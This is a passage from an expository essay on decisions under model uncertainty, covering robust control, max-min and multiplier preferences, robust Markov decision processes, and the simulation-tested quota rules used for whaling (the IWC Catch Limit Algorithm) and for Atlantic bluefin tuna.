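| 150 | 427,500 | 75 | 4,400 | 10,700 |

The robust rule gives up a quarter of the profit if the planning model is right. It matches the ordinary rule only when demand eventually falls by about 50, half of the highest price anyone would pay. QuantEcon plots the same trade-off as one band per rule, spanning the best and worst values that distortions of each size can produce. The robust band is narrower, but the ordinary rule does better when the distortion is small. In the last row of the table, the ordinary firm ends up selling at a negative price, a sign that the straight-line demand curve no longer makes sense.

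A higher θ penalizes distortion more heavily, so the opponent distorts less and the robust rule approaches the ordinary one. Against the opponent's best play, output settles at 98/(1 + 0.086/θ). That is 18.5 units at θ = 0.02 and only 2.2 at θ = 0.002, the other value that QuantEcon plots.

### Choosing θ by asking what the data could rule out

θ is hard to choose by intuition, so it helps to know how far the opponent's model is from the planning model. The usual measure is *relative entropy*. For a distorted distribution p and a planning distribution q, it is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, and it is zero only if the two are identical. When the data come from p, each observation adds this much evidence for p over q on average, so relative entropy determines how quickly a statistician could tell them apart. Shifting the mean of a standard normal distribution by w gives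 a relative entropy of w²/2, so a penalty of θ per unit of w² equals a penalty of 2θ per unit of relative entropy.

Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using detection-error probabilities to limit how much robustness is plausible. Take the planning model and the opponent's model, generate T observations from one of them, and let a statistician pick whichever model makes the data likelier. The detection-error probability is the chance that the statistician picks wrongly, averaged over the two cases. For a constant push w it is

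Φ(−|w|·√T / 2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. At 0.5 the statistician might as well toss a coin. Near zero, the data would already have exposed the opponent's model, so there is little point in fearing it.

The monopolist's θ of 0.02 fails this test badly. At that value the opponent pushes every shock by more than 150 standard deviations, which a single observation would reveal. If the firm has 100 past observations and wants an error probability of 10%, the push is 0.26 standard deviations, which requires a θ of about 66, more than 3,000 times QuantEcon's value. A distortion of that size costs the ordinary firm about 0.2% of its profit, and the robust rule hardly differs from the ordinary one. QuantEcon's parameters make the method easy to see in a graph, but they would be a poor guide for an actual firm.

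The demand shocks are also tiny, at 0.05 against a price of 51. Relative entropy measures distance in units of the model's own noise, so a firm that thinks it can forecast demand almost perfectly must treat a drop of 10 as nearly impossible. If the shocks had a standard deviation of 5, a push of 0.2 would be enough to cause a drop of 10, and a statistician with 100 observations would miss it 16% of the time.

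Small doubts can matter a lot when their effects accumulate. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, applied the test to a puzzle about share prices, and QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* reworks their calculation. Shares have paid so much more than safe bonds that explaining the gap by risk aversion alone requires a risk-aversion coefficient γ of about 50 in one model of consumption growth and 75 in another. Nobody is that risk-averse when buying insurance. But if θ = 1/((1−β)(γ−1)), the same equations also describe a consumer with ordinary risk aversion who fears that the growth model is wrong.

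With 235 quarters of data and a 10% error probability, the feared model lowers each shock by 0.167 standard deviations. Consumption then grows by 0.41% a quarter instead of 0.495%. This difference would be hard to detect in the data, but after sixty years it leaves consumption 18% lower. In QuantEcon's calculation, the consumer would need compensation of 0.25% of consumption for the well-understood fluctuations alone, and about 8.9% once doubts about the model are included.

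The same 10% error probability corresponds to γ = 34 in one growth model and γ = 168 in the other, so a θ chosen for one planning model can't simply be reused in another. When Barillas and colleagues held the error probability fixed instead, they obtained almost identical asset prices from the two models.

### Doubting which model is right, and doubting all of them

Decision theorists came to similar rules from a different direction. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below one third, and the second implies that it is above one third. *Multiple Priors Preferences and Financial Markets* (Schneider, 2010) gives this contradiction, known as the Ellsberg paradox, as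 the reason for moving beyond a single probability distribution.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's answer, from 1989, is *max-min expected utility*. The decision maker holds a set of distributions, values each option by its expected utility under the least favourable one, and chooses the option with the highest such value. Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier preferences* start from one distribution q and let an opponent move to any other at a price λ per unit of relative entropy. The value of an option with utility u is then

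−λ·ln E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

The average gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and the extra weight grows as λ falls.

The two rules deal with different worries, since a planner may be unsure which of several listed models is right and may also suspect that none of them is. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) combines the two. The listed models are "structured" because someone has reasons for believing in them. All other distributions are "unstructured" and serve only as a "protective belt" around the list. An option's value is its lowest multiplier value over the listed models. As λ grows without limit, the belt disappears and plain max-min remains. A max-min planner is therefore neutral about misspecification in the paper's sense, worrying about which listed model holds but acting as if one of them does.

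A shop can either expand, earning 100 if sales are good and nothing if they are bad, or stay as it is and earn 35 for certain. One listed model puts the chance of good sales at 0.5 and the other at 0.4. Expansion is worth 45 if the two models are weighted equally and 40 under max-min, so both methods favour expanding. With λ = 100, the opponent cuts the chance in the model with the lower chance from 0.4 to about 0.2, and expansion is worth 29, so the shop stays as it is. With λ = 1,000, expansion is worth 38.8, so the shop expands.

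Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, averages the multiplier values over the listed models instead of taking the lowest, which gives 33.6 here for λ = 100. Lanzani also lets the agent's fear of misspecification fade when the listed models explain past outcomes well and grow when they don't. One way of adjusting this fear, based on how well the models do in a likelihood test, is the only one that guarantees the agent at least the max-min payoff even if every listed model is wrong, without lowering the long-run payoff if one of them is right.

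An agent who excuses too many of the models' failures ends up trusting the best listed model completely, and one who excuses too few ends up with max-min. Even the sensible agent may keep switching between cautious and bold actions. When it acts cautiously, the models explain the results, so its fear that they are wrong fades and it acts more boldly. The results then surprise it, and it becomes cautious again. Lanzani uses this cycle to account for past swings in monetary policy.

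### Letting nature choose in every state

The monopolist's problem is a special case of a *robust Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state s and the action a. In the robust version the planner knows only a set of possible distributions, P(s,a), for each pair. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that the best worst-case policy satisfies

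V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s,a), of { r(s,a) + γ·Σ p(s')V(s') },

where r is the reward and γ is now a discount factor below 1. Applying the right-hand side again and again shrinks any error in V by a factor of at least γ each time, so a computer can solve the problem much like an ordinary one.

This works only if nature, the imaginary opponent, can choose separately for each state and action, an assumption called *rectangularity*. It makes the planner pessimistic, because nature can combine bad outcomes in ways that no single model of the world would allow.

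A market stall sells sunscreen this week and umbrellas next week. It earns 10 in a week whose weather suits the goods and nothing otherwise. The chance of rain, r, is the same in both weeks and lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Over the two weeks the stall earns 10(1 − r) + 10r on average, which is 10 whatever r is. A robust Markov decision process works backwards and picks the worst r separately for each week. That is 0.3 in the umbrella week and 0.7 in the sunscreen week, so it values each week at 3 and the stall at 6. If the owner could rent the stall out for both weeks for a sure 8, the robust planner would take the 8 and give up a guaranteed average of 10.

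Over fifty alternating weeks the planner would count on 150 when the true guarantee is 250. To avoid this, the planner would have to hold r fixed across weeks. Then the worst r for one week depends on what the planner does in the others, so it can no longer solve the problem by working backwards, and in general the problem is NP-hard. The same difficulty arises if Hansen and Sargent's opponent has a fixed total amount of distortion, since any it uses today is unavailable tomorrow. Penalizing distortion at a constant rate θ in each period separates the periods again, which is a large part of θ's appeal.

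In practice, a crude robust set can still help. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained controllers on nine simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The controllers acted in the normal simulator, but the robust ones updated their value estimates using the worst of three variants, for example three pole lengths. The robust controllers beat the ordinary ones on three variants they had not trained on. A "soft-robust" version that used the average of the variants also beat them, and giving the ordinary learner far more varied data did not close the gap. But the researchers picked the variants by hand, and the test variants changed the same property as the training variants, such as pole length. The results are therefore little evidence of how the controllers would handle a fault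 that nobody thought to vary.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In all of these methods, the planner starts with a complete model and allows for errors in it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) starts from incomplete hypotheses instead. For example, a household robot might predict how a cup moves when pushed but have no good probabilities for what the people in the room will do. A complete model that included the truth would be far too large for the robot to hold. Demski and Garrabrant raised this difficulty about agents embedded in their world.

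In this framework, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. (In a convex set, any mixture of two members is also a member.) M allows the actual distribution in each round to be any member of the set for the action taken, and to depend on everything that has happened so far. M is true if the actual distribution is always in that set, so several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, the monopolist can use the hypothesis "any output below 50 units sells for at least 60", even though it makes no prediction for larger outputs.

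The guaranteed reward per round under a hypothesis is the highest worst-case reward that any action offers. *Regret* after T rounds is T times this guarantee minus the agent's total reward, in the least favourable environment the hypothesis allows. A problem is learnable if some algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T raised to some power below 1 for every hypothesis. The agent's average reward then ends up at least as high as the highest guarantee among the true hypotheses.

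The usual benchmark in adversarial learning, the best fixed behaviour in hindsight, is more demanding. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

The algorithm alternates between estimating and acting. The estimator works like a betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor with a true hypothesis profits whenever the market's forecast is very wrong, but the total wealth is fixed, so the forecast can't be very wrong for long.

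The market also needs a bettor who always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that some action yields at least 0.7, the action actually yields 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high, and only this bettor profits from correcting it. The agent then picks its actions so that, for any hypothesis it can't yet distinguish from the forecast, it either loses little reward or gains evidence.

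For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is at most about H·√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. This bound grows with the square root of T, while the best earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. The new bound also has one fewer factor of H, but only because it makes a stricter assumption about the size of the rewards. Ignoring that factor and the constants, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can match the bound is an open question.

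The result matters here because Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the world itself, or from a simulator too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. Most work on robust reinforcement learning instead trains the agent in a simulator and protects it against worlds within some distance of that simulator, which requires a good simulator.

### Is the worst case a good guide?

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims, a macroeconomist who favoured assigning probabilities to everything uncertain, objects that max-min choices violate the sure-thing principle. The principle requires that if you would prefer one option whether or not an event happens, you also prefer it before finding out. Someone who violates it can accept a set of bets that loses money for certain. Suppose you own a ticket that pays 100 if it rains and another that pays 100 if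 it doesn't, and you think the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. Valued separately by their worst cases, each is worth 30, so you would sell each for 31. You would then have swapped a sure 100 for 62. The stall owner who rents out for 8 makes the same mistake.

Part of the answer is that valuing the tickets together avoids the loss, as a shared r does for the stall. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also defend the rule as a cautious way to make choices that the models don't settle. If every listed model, with its protective belt, favours one option, the planner takes it and falls back on caution only when the models disagree.

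The disagreement narrows because the robust rule for a given θ is also the best rule for an ordinary planner who fully believes the opponent's distorted model. Sims suggests using max-min to find beliefs worth considering, and rejecting the result if those beliefs are absurd. That test would clearly rule out the monopolist's θ of 0.02. In an interview with George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, which the blogger himaginary (2012) quotes in *ロバスト制御理論とカリブレーション*, Sargent attributes the disagreement to Sims's view that leaving the Bayesian framework is unwise. He adds that Sims's early work on approximation error was an important inspiration for robustness.

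Sims's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that researchers allow carefully for small, convenient errors and call the result robust, while still assuming the controversial things outright. His examples in 2001 were models for central banks that put error margins on their coefficients but ruled out any effect of long-run inflation on the best level of output, and ignored that interest rates have trouble going below zero.

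The monopolist has the same problem. The column C lets the opponent disturb only demand, so the firm guards against errors in its demand model but treats the cost of changing output as known exactly. Relative entropy adds another restriction, because the opponent can never use an event that has zero probability under the planning model. The firm could add shocks to the cost equation too, but someone would first have to suspect that the equation was wrong.

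The set of models is itself a guess, and a rule that is robust over the wrong set may be no safer than an ordinary one. Detection-error probabilities make the guess less arbitrary, and Lanzani's agent revises it after surprises. Both rely on past data, so they can show that a feared model would have been detectable in the last hundred periods, but not that next year will resemble those periods.

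## Whaling quotas set by a deliberately simple population model

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, voted to pause commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. According to the IWC's own history, *The 'moratorium'*, its members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, and the scientific information was too uncertain for them to agree on catch limits.

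Kirkwood and Smith, in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, describe how catch limits had been set until then. For each stock (a group of whales managed as one population), the IWC's Scientific Committee used all the available data to find the best estimates of the stock's size, history and productivity. It then recommended a catch that would keep the stock at its most productive level or move it there. This was certainty equivalence, since the catch was calculated as if the estimates were exact. The committee had to agree on those estimates, but the data were too poor to settle disagreements. If a survey can be off by 20%, a stock that grows by 1% a year needs about 18 years to grow by that much.

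The Committee spent the following years developing a replacement, the *Revised Management Procedure* (RMP), built around the *Catch Limit Algorithm* (CLA), which Justin Cooke designed. Cooke (1999), in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms*, explains that the risk of any single quota depends on how managers will set later ones. Taking 500 whales a year may be dangerous if nobody will revise the number, but harmless if managers will cut it in time when the population declines. Cooke therefore recommends judging whole procedures instead of single quotas, by simulating how each would behave over many years. Scientists who disagree about the number of whales can still agree that one procedure works better than another under all of their competing views.

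The IWC first set three objectives: stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of a stock falling below 54% of carrying capacity (the number of whales the environment can support), and the highest continuing catch. The risk objective took priority over the other two. The 54% threshold came from the previous management procedure, and Kirkwood and Smith call it essentially arbitrary.

Five competing procedures each managed simulated whale stocks for 100 years, at least 100 times per scenario. The Committee recorded the catches, how much they varied, the smallest size each stock reached, the lowest stock size at which a procedure still allowed whaling, and how much whaling delayed a depleted stock's recovery. The procedures differed little in the mild scenarios but much more in the difficult ones. All performed satisfactorily overall, and in 1991 the Committee judged Cooke's the best. Kirkwood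 and Smith add that making a procedure's population model more realistic did not necessarily improve its performance.

### The algorithm

The CLA needs the catch in every past year, which it treats as exact, and a series of survey estimates with their standard errors. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, set out the equations. The planning model describes the stock by a single number, P(t), with no ages or sexes:

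P(t+1) = P(t) − C(t) + 1.4184·μ·P(t)·(1 − (P(t)/P(0))²).

C(t) is the catch, P(0) the stock before whaling began, and μ its productivity. Growth is zero when the stock is at its original size, and the number of whales added each year is largest at about 58% of that size. Because 1.4184 × (1 − 0.54²) is 1.005, μ is almost exactly the yearly growth rate of a stock at 54% of its original size.

The algorithm treats three numbers as unknown: μ, the fraction D of the original stock that is left now, and the survey bias b, where b = 1.5 means that surveys overestimate the number of whales by 50%. For a given catch history, μ and D determine the size of the stock in every past year. The algorithm starts from *uniform priors*, which make every value in a range equally likely before it uses any survey data. The ranges are 0 to 5% for μ, 0 to 1 for D, and 0 to 1.67 for b.

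Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each combination by its likelihood, which is the probability of the survey results given that combination. The CLA first raises the likelihood to the power 1/16. This is the same as multiplying the variance of every survey by 16, so a survey with a standard error of 20% counts as if the error were 80%. Sixteen equally good surveys together carry as much weight as one normally would.

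Aldrin and colleagues say that the purpose of weakening the evidence is robustness. Bayes' rule assumes that some combination of μ, D and b is true. If the real whales don't follow the planning model, no combination is true, but the probabilities still concentrate on the least wrong one as surveys accumulate, so a wrong answer ends up with a high probability. Weakening the evidence slows this down. Skogestad's repair of Doyle's controller also used fictitious noise, but there it made the filter rely more on its measurements.

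Each combination also implies a catch, which would be the limit if that combination were known to be true:

L = 3·μ·(D − 0.54)·P if D is above 0.54, and 0 otherwise,

where P is the present stock. The probabilities of the combinations give a probability distribution for L (the posterior), and the quota is a chosen percentile of it. In the standard version this is roughly the 40th, so the algorithm considers it more likely than not that a larger catch would be safe. Poor surveys spread the distribution out, which usually lowers the quota.

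### One quota worked out

Suppose whalers took 10,000 whales from an untouched stock in one season last year, and a survey has since estimated the stock at 30,000 whales, with a standard error of 20%. (Real stocks have decades of catches, so the calculation needs a computer.) An untouched stock doesn't grow in the planning model, so μ has had no effect so far, and all values from 0 to 5% remain equally likely.

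If a fraction D of the original stock is left, the missing 10,000 whales are the other 1 − D, so the present stock is 10,000·D/(1 − D). That is about 11,700 whales at D = 0.54, 30,000 at 0.75 and 90,000 at 0.9. The survey is consistent with 30,000 whales counted without bias, or with 20,000 whales overcounted by 50%. Weighing all combinations of stock size and survey bias, with the survey given one-sixteenth of its full weight, gives a 17% probability that the stock is below 54% of its original size.

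With μ = 2.5% and D = 0.75, the catch is 3 × 0.025 × 0.21 × 30,000, or about 470 whales. With μ = 1% and D = 0.65, the stock is 18,600 and the catch is only 61. When all the combinations are ordered by catch, the quota is the catch with 40.15% of the total probability at or below it, which here is about 133 whales. A planner who trusted the survey completely and put μ in the middle of its range would have allowed 470.

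The table shows the quota for this stock at two percentiles, with and without the weakening.

| Percentile | Survey at full strength | Survey at one-sixteenth strength |
|---|---|---|
| 40.15% | about 270 | about 130 |
| 52.22% | about 390 | about 270 |

If the whalers had taken 20,000 whales, the same survey, taken at face value, would put the stock at 60% of its original size. The probability that the stock is below 54% would be 37%, and the quota at the lower percentile would fall to about 15 whales. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) shows that the quota is zero once that probability reaches the chosen percentile. Whaling therefore usually stops before the stock has fallen to 54%, and it stops earlier when the surveys are worse.

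Aldrin and colleagues object to setting quotas at percentiles above 50%. More uncertainty raises these percentiles, so a worse survey could lead to a larger quota. Norway was using 52.22% for its minke whales in 2006. The problem doesn't appear in the invented example because much of the added uncertainty concerns stock levels below the 54% threshold, where the implied catch is zero. It is more likely to matter for a stock that is clearly well above the threshold.

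### The simulated whales

The simulator for the whale trials tracks males and females of every age. The birth rate depends on the number of mature whales, and at carrying capacity births exactly balance natural deaths. The planning model has none of these features, not even a delay between a whale's birth and its first calf.

Each run starts with 30 years of past catches. The program generates a survey with random error, usually every five years, and passes the result to the CLA, which sets a quota without access to the true stock size. Whalers take the whole quota, the simulated stock changes, and the cycle repeats. Given the catches, the stock follows a fixed path, so in most trials all the randomness comes from the surveys.

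The base cases combine a stock at 99%, 60% or 30% of capacity with a productivity of 1% or 4%. Productivity here means the largest catch that a stock can sustain, as a share of the stock at that level. The other trials break the algorithm's assumptions on purpose. Aldrin and colleagues reran a selection of them, including these:

| In the simulator | In the planning model |
|---|---|
| Surveys report 50% too many whales, or 50% too few | Any constant bias up to 67% too many |
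| Whalers really took twice the catch on record | The record is exact |
| A sudden event halves the stock, every 50 years on average | No such events |
| Capacity doubles or halves over 100 years | Capacity never changes |
| The stock starts at 5% of capacity | Any level is equally likely |

Five settings of the Catch Limit Algorithm (CLA) were tested, three traditional ones and two new ones that allowed larger catches. The setting with the largest catches pushed the stock too low, with appreciable probability, in six of the trials. In three of these, surveys overcounted the whales, and in another, the catch record showed half of the true catch. The other four settings held up better, but there was a subtler problem in a trial where the sea's capacity for whales doubled. In the worst 5% of runs, one setting left the stock at only 35% of the new capacity, although this was about 70% of the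 original capacity and would look safe by that measure. The planning model can't detect this problem because it measures every stock against its size before whaling.

Kirkwood and Smith point out that it is nearly always possible to find a hypothesis under which a given rule fails, so the choice of which trials to include should depend on how credible each hypothesis is. They cite a ranking by Punt and Smith in which hypotheses supported by data on the same species and region come first, followed by those supported by data on a similar species or another region, and then by data on any species. The strength of the theory behind a hypothesis also counts. This ranking makes the choice of trials less arbitrary, but hypotheses that nobody has data on end up near the bottom.

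### Tuned to end in a hundred years

The designers tuned the CLA in a single base case, with a stock near carrying capacity and a productivity of 1%. They adjusted the percentile until the median stock after 100 years of management reached a target. Aldrin and colleagues then extended the simulation to 300 years under the same rules.

| Target after 100 years | Percentile | Median stock after 300 years |
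|---|---|---|
| 0.72 of capacity | 40.15% | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 46.29% | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 52.22% | 0.73 |

The targets differ by 12 points, but two centuries later the stocks differ by only 3. On average, the stock was lowest slightly before year 100 and then rose until about year 300. Because whales breed so slowly, the tuning had fixed the stock's size at a time when it was still near its minimum.

The planning model suggests why the percentile has so little effect in the end. Suppose the algorithm knew the stock exactly. The stock would then settle where the catch equals the growth,

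3μ·(D − 0.54) = 1.4184·μ·(1 − D²).

μ cancels, and the solution is D = 0.75, close to all three results. The percentile matters only while the algorithm is uncertain. Surveys accumulate over 300 years, even at one-sixteenth strength, and as the distribution of L narrows its percentiles move closer together. Most of the choice between 0.72 and 0.60 was therefore a choice about how many whales to take in the first century.

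Stocks ended above target under all three rules, so in this case the mistake favoured the whales. But a government that asked for 60% of capacity would eventually get 73%, and smaller catches than it expected. Raising the percentile doesn't fix this. In a later version of the tuning trial, which measured productivity against all whales except calves, percentiles of 60% and 80% both left the median stock at 0.70 of capacity after 300 years.

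Aldrin and colleagues got better results by fixing the percentile at 50% and tuning the slope in the formula for L, which had always been 3. A slope of 4.72 gave a median of 0.69 after 300 years, and 9.34 gave 0.66. Putting these slopes into the equation above gives 0.70 and 0.63, so the planning model, which has no age structure, predicts roughly where the simulated stock will end up. A companion report, *Variants of the Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006), tested six variants that adjusted the slope or the 54% threshold, some also with a different percentile or a wider range for μ. None was best overall. The variant with the wider range did best on a depleted but productive stock, but allowed too much whaling on a half-depleted stock that grew slowly.

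The length of the simulation is a modelling choice, and lengthening it has drawbacks. Computing time grows faster than the number of years, because each new quota uses a longer record, and in a few trials the stock was still changing appreciably after 300 years. Governments also may not keep the same quota rule for three centuries. The first hundred years are what matter to whalers now alive, and over that period the traditional tuning worked as intended.

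### Two populations counted as one

The discussion so far assumes that the surveys and the catches cover the same population of whales. If two populations feed in neighbouring waters and the managers mistake them for one, the CLA sets a quota from the combined count. Whalers who prefer short trips may then take the whole quota from the population nearer the coast.

The original trials included pairs of populations with no exchange of whales, and pairs in which 0.5% of the whales moved permanently from one to the other each year. The CLA protected the hunted population poorly when catches were concentrated on it, and some movement between the two helped. The trials did not include a range of movement rates, so they were not enough to determine how much movement makes it safe to treat two populations as one.

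In *Defining the appropriate ‘Unit-To-Conserve’ under the International Whaling Commission’s Revised Management Procedure* (2013), Martien, Gregovich and Punt simulated two whale populations with a combined carrying capacity of 7,500. The coastal population started at 30% of its capacity and the offshore one at 99%. The Catch Limit Algorithm (CLA) set catch limits for them as a single stock for 100 years, and whalers took the whole catch from the coastal population as long as it had enough whales. The test was whether the coastal population recovered to 54% of its capacity.

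With two equal populations and a productivity of 4%, it always recovered. With a productivity of 1%, it recovered in fewer than 10% of runs when the movement rate was 0.05% a year or less, and in 69% of runs at 0.5% a year, the highest rate tried.

More precise surveys put the coastal population at greater risk, because the CLA allows larger catches when the count is more precise, and here the count covered the wrong set of whales. Martien and colleagues tried an unrealistically precise survey, with an error of 4%, in the favourable case of 4% productivity and 0.5% movement. The coastal population recovered in only 73% of runs when it made up half of the total, and did not recover reliably when its share was smaller. When it made up a tenth, whalers wiped it out early in every run. The algorithm then managed the remaining population well because it really was a single stock. As a result,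 the total catch over the century was more than double the catch when the coastal population made up a fifth, and an evaluation based only on catches would have ranked this as a success.

With a realistic survey error of 30%, the same small population did recover, because poor data kept the quotas low. The RMP's guidelines partly allow for this by requiring a reported survey error of at least 15%, but at 17% the population that made up a tenth of the total still failed to recover.

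The problem is hard to rule out with data. A movement rate of 0.5% a year leaves so little genetic difference between two populations that most methods can't detect it, and whales' large numbers and long lives reduce the difference further. Martien and colleagues therefore recommend taking even weak evidence of separate populations seriously and spreading the catch over a wide area.

The RMP already spreads the catch by having managers set limits for "Small Areas", each of which should hold either one stock or several that mix so thoroughly that whalers take them in proportion to their numbers (Hammond and Donovan, 2024, *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*). The less managers know about the stocks, the more Small Areas they draw. Before anyone uses the procedure on a real stock, scientists also run trials designed for that stock. For example, an IWC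 sub-committee ran one set of trials for Bryde's whales in the Pacific in which two stocks kept apart and another in which they mixed in a shared zone.

These trials don't show which hypothesis is true. Another IWC sub-committee noted that the trials are meant to provide robust management advice, and that they don't show a stock's "status" in the sense the Commission usually expects, which is its size relative to its unexploited level.

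### Who uses it

The IWC accepted the RMP in 1994 but has never set a commercial quota with it. *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) asked the IWC's Secretary to investigate past catch data, and the Scientific Committee to work out what the findings meant for the trials of each stock. The Commission also wanted an inspection and observation scheme in place before whaling resumed. Its members negotiated over the scheme for twelve years, arguing about observers on ships, DNA registers of whale meat, who would pay, and whether completing the scheme should end the moratorium. In 2005 a Japanese proposal that would have lifted the moratorium got 23 votes in favour and 29 against, short of the three-quarters majority it needed. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse. The moratorium is still in force in 2026.

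Norway and Japan use the algorithm on their own authority. Norway applied it to minke whales in the north-east Atlantic, with the 52.22% percentile mentioned above. Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019, using the Norwegian program with a tuning level of 0.6. *Catch limits for western North Pacific fin whales* (2023), by Japan's RMP Team, gives a limit of 205 fin whales a year from an estimated population of 19,734. The team's *A revision of the catch limits*, from about 2024, gives 154 for Bryde's whales and 56 for sei whales, from estimates of 16,518 and 15,455. The IWC's guidelines call for a new calculation at least every six years, so the next are due by about 2029 for fin whales and 2030 for the other two.

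Japan's whalers hunt only in national waters, but their catch limits are based on areas that reach far out into the Pacific, much like the situation that Martien and colleagues simulated. The limits therefore depend on the whales near Japan mixing with the rest. The evidence for sei whales mostly supports mixing. Parents and offspring were found on both sides of the boundary of Japan's waters, and satellite tags showed whales ranging widely. One kind of DNA differed significantly between whales inside and outside the boundary. The team that set the limit attributed this to related females feeding near the same coast, and concluded that there was no separate coastal stock. As a precaution, it based the limit on the smallest of three candidate areas, which holds fewer than half of the 33,016 whales in the largest.

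The thesis *Evaluation of the International Whaling Commission's revised management procedure* (2011) tested the algorithm on a simulated long-lived groundfish and found that it closed the fishery much less often than a simpler rule did, with similar average catches.

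## Tuna quotas: a rule tuned in simulation and then used at sea

The whaling scientists judged a quota rule by simulating its effect on a population of animals over decades. Their method spread to fisheries under the name *management strategy evaluation* (MSE). García, Altuna-Etxabe and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Project "External Review of the Overall ICCAT MSE Process"*, credit the whaling commission with pioneering it and list later uses, including in South African fisheries and the Bay of Biscay anchovy fishery.

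An evaluation usually starts with managers stating their goals, for example a 60% chance of a healthy stock and no sudden cuts in quota. Scientists then build several simulators and fit each one to the historical data under different assumptions. Teams propose candidate rules, specifying every detail, including the data used, so that a computer can apply them without human judgement. Each rule then goes through the same cycle of data, quota and catch as in the whale trials. Designers often tune the candidates to the same conservation target before comparing them, because otherwise a rule may produce larger catches simply by allowing heavier fishing. The managers choose a rule and agree to follow it for several years, instead of negotiating a new quota after every stock assessment.

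### Two stocks that mix

Atlantic bluefin tuna have two main spawning grounds, the Mediterranean and the Gulf of Mexico. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets one catch limit for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean and a much smaller one for the western Atlantic. The fish cross between the two areas, so western boats catch many tuna born in the Mediterranean, and eastern boats can catch fish from the small western stock. Yet for years scientists assessed each side as if it held a separate population.

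The simulators for the bluefin evaluation therefore had to track both stocks. They divide the ocean into seven areas and the year into quarters, and they use electronic tags, genetics and the chemistry of the fishes' ear bones to estimate where each stock swims. Work on them began around 2015, and ICCAT's scientists adopted them in 2021. García and colleagues attribute the delay to problems with the existing stock assessments, managers and experts who were new to the method, and a lack of firm deadlines. The process took so long that the simulators needed new data before it ended, which delayed it further.

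The scientists had no single best simulator, so they built a grid of them from the questions they couldn't settle: how large each stock is, how many young fish to expect in future, how early the fish spawn and how many die naturally (treated as one question), and how far to trust the records of fish lengths. Three scenarios for young fish and two options for each other question, counting the two stocks' sizes separately, give 48 combinations. One of the three scenarios starts like another and switches later, so the grid needed only 32 fitted models.

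### The rule

The rule that ICCAT adopted in 2022, called BR, is far simpler than any of these. Doug Butterworth and Rebecca Rademeyer of the University of Cape Town designed it, and *Short-Term Contract for the Additional BFT MSE Work for 2025* (Butterworth, 2025) gives the full formula. It uses ten abundance indices, five for each side of the ocean. An index is a yearly number that should rise and fall with the number of fish, such as the catch per hook on Japanese longlines or a count of larvae in the Gulf of Mexico.

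The calculation for the western limit goes like this:

1. Divide each index by its own average over a period when it was fairly stable, so that 1 means "as usual".
2. Take a weighted average J of the five indices, with less weight on the noisier ones.
3. Average J over the three most recent years with data.
4. Compute the limit as 2,269 tonnes × β × J/J(2017), where 2,269 tonnes is the western catch in 2020 and β is a tuning parameter. If J is below 1, use J² in place of J, so that the fishery takes a smaller share of a smaller stock.
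5. Compare the result with the previous limit and apply only the square root of the ratio. The limit may rise by at most 20% and fall by at most 35% at a time.

The eastern limit has the same form, with its own indices and a tuning parameter α. If an index is missing in some year, the rule drops it from that year's average. For example, scientists discarded the 2023 and 2024 values of the Moroccan and Portuguese trap index because the fishing operations behind it had changed so much.

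Like the fraction θ in the canal example, the square root in the last step applies only part of the planned change. In 2025 the rule lowered the western limit by 6%, from 2,726 to 2,568 tonnes. This implies that step 4 gave about 2,420 tonnes, a fall of 11%. In the east, the square root reduced a planned rise of about 42% to 19%.

BR has no population model. Its planning model is little more than the assumption that the indices are proportional to the number of fish, plus the aim of catching a fixed share of them. Catching a fixed share is self-correcting, since a stock of size B that grows by rB(1 − B/K) a year and loses hB to fishing settles at K(1 − h/r). The largest lasting catch comes from h = r/2, whatever the carrying capacity K. But the rule sets the quota in tonnes. The western share is the quota divided by the true tonnage in the sea, and the indices show only whether that tonnage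 is rising or falling, so the simulators have to supply its absolute size.

Butterworth and Rademeyer tuned α and β until each stock had a 60% chance of being in the "green quadrant", where the stock is large enough to support its maximum sustainable yield and fishing pressure is no higher than that yield allows. ICCAT also wanted less than a 15% chance of either stock falling below 40% of the size that gives this yield. Because α and β were tuned to reach 60%, that figure isn't evidence that the rule works well.

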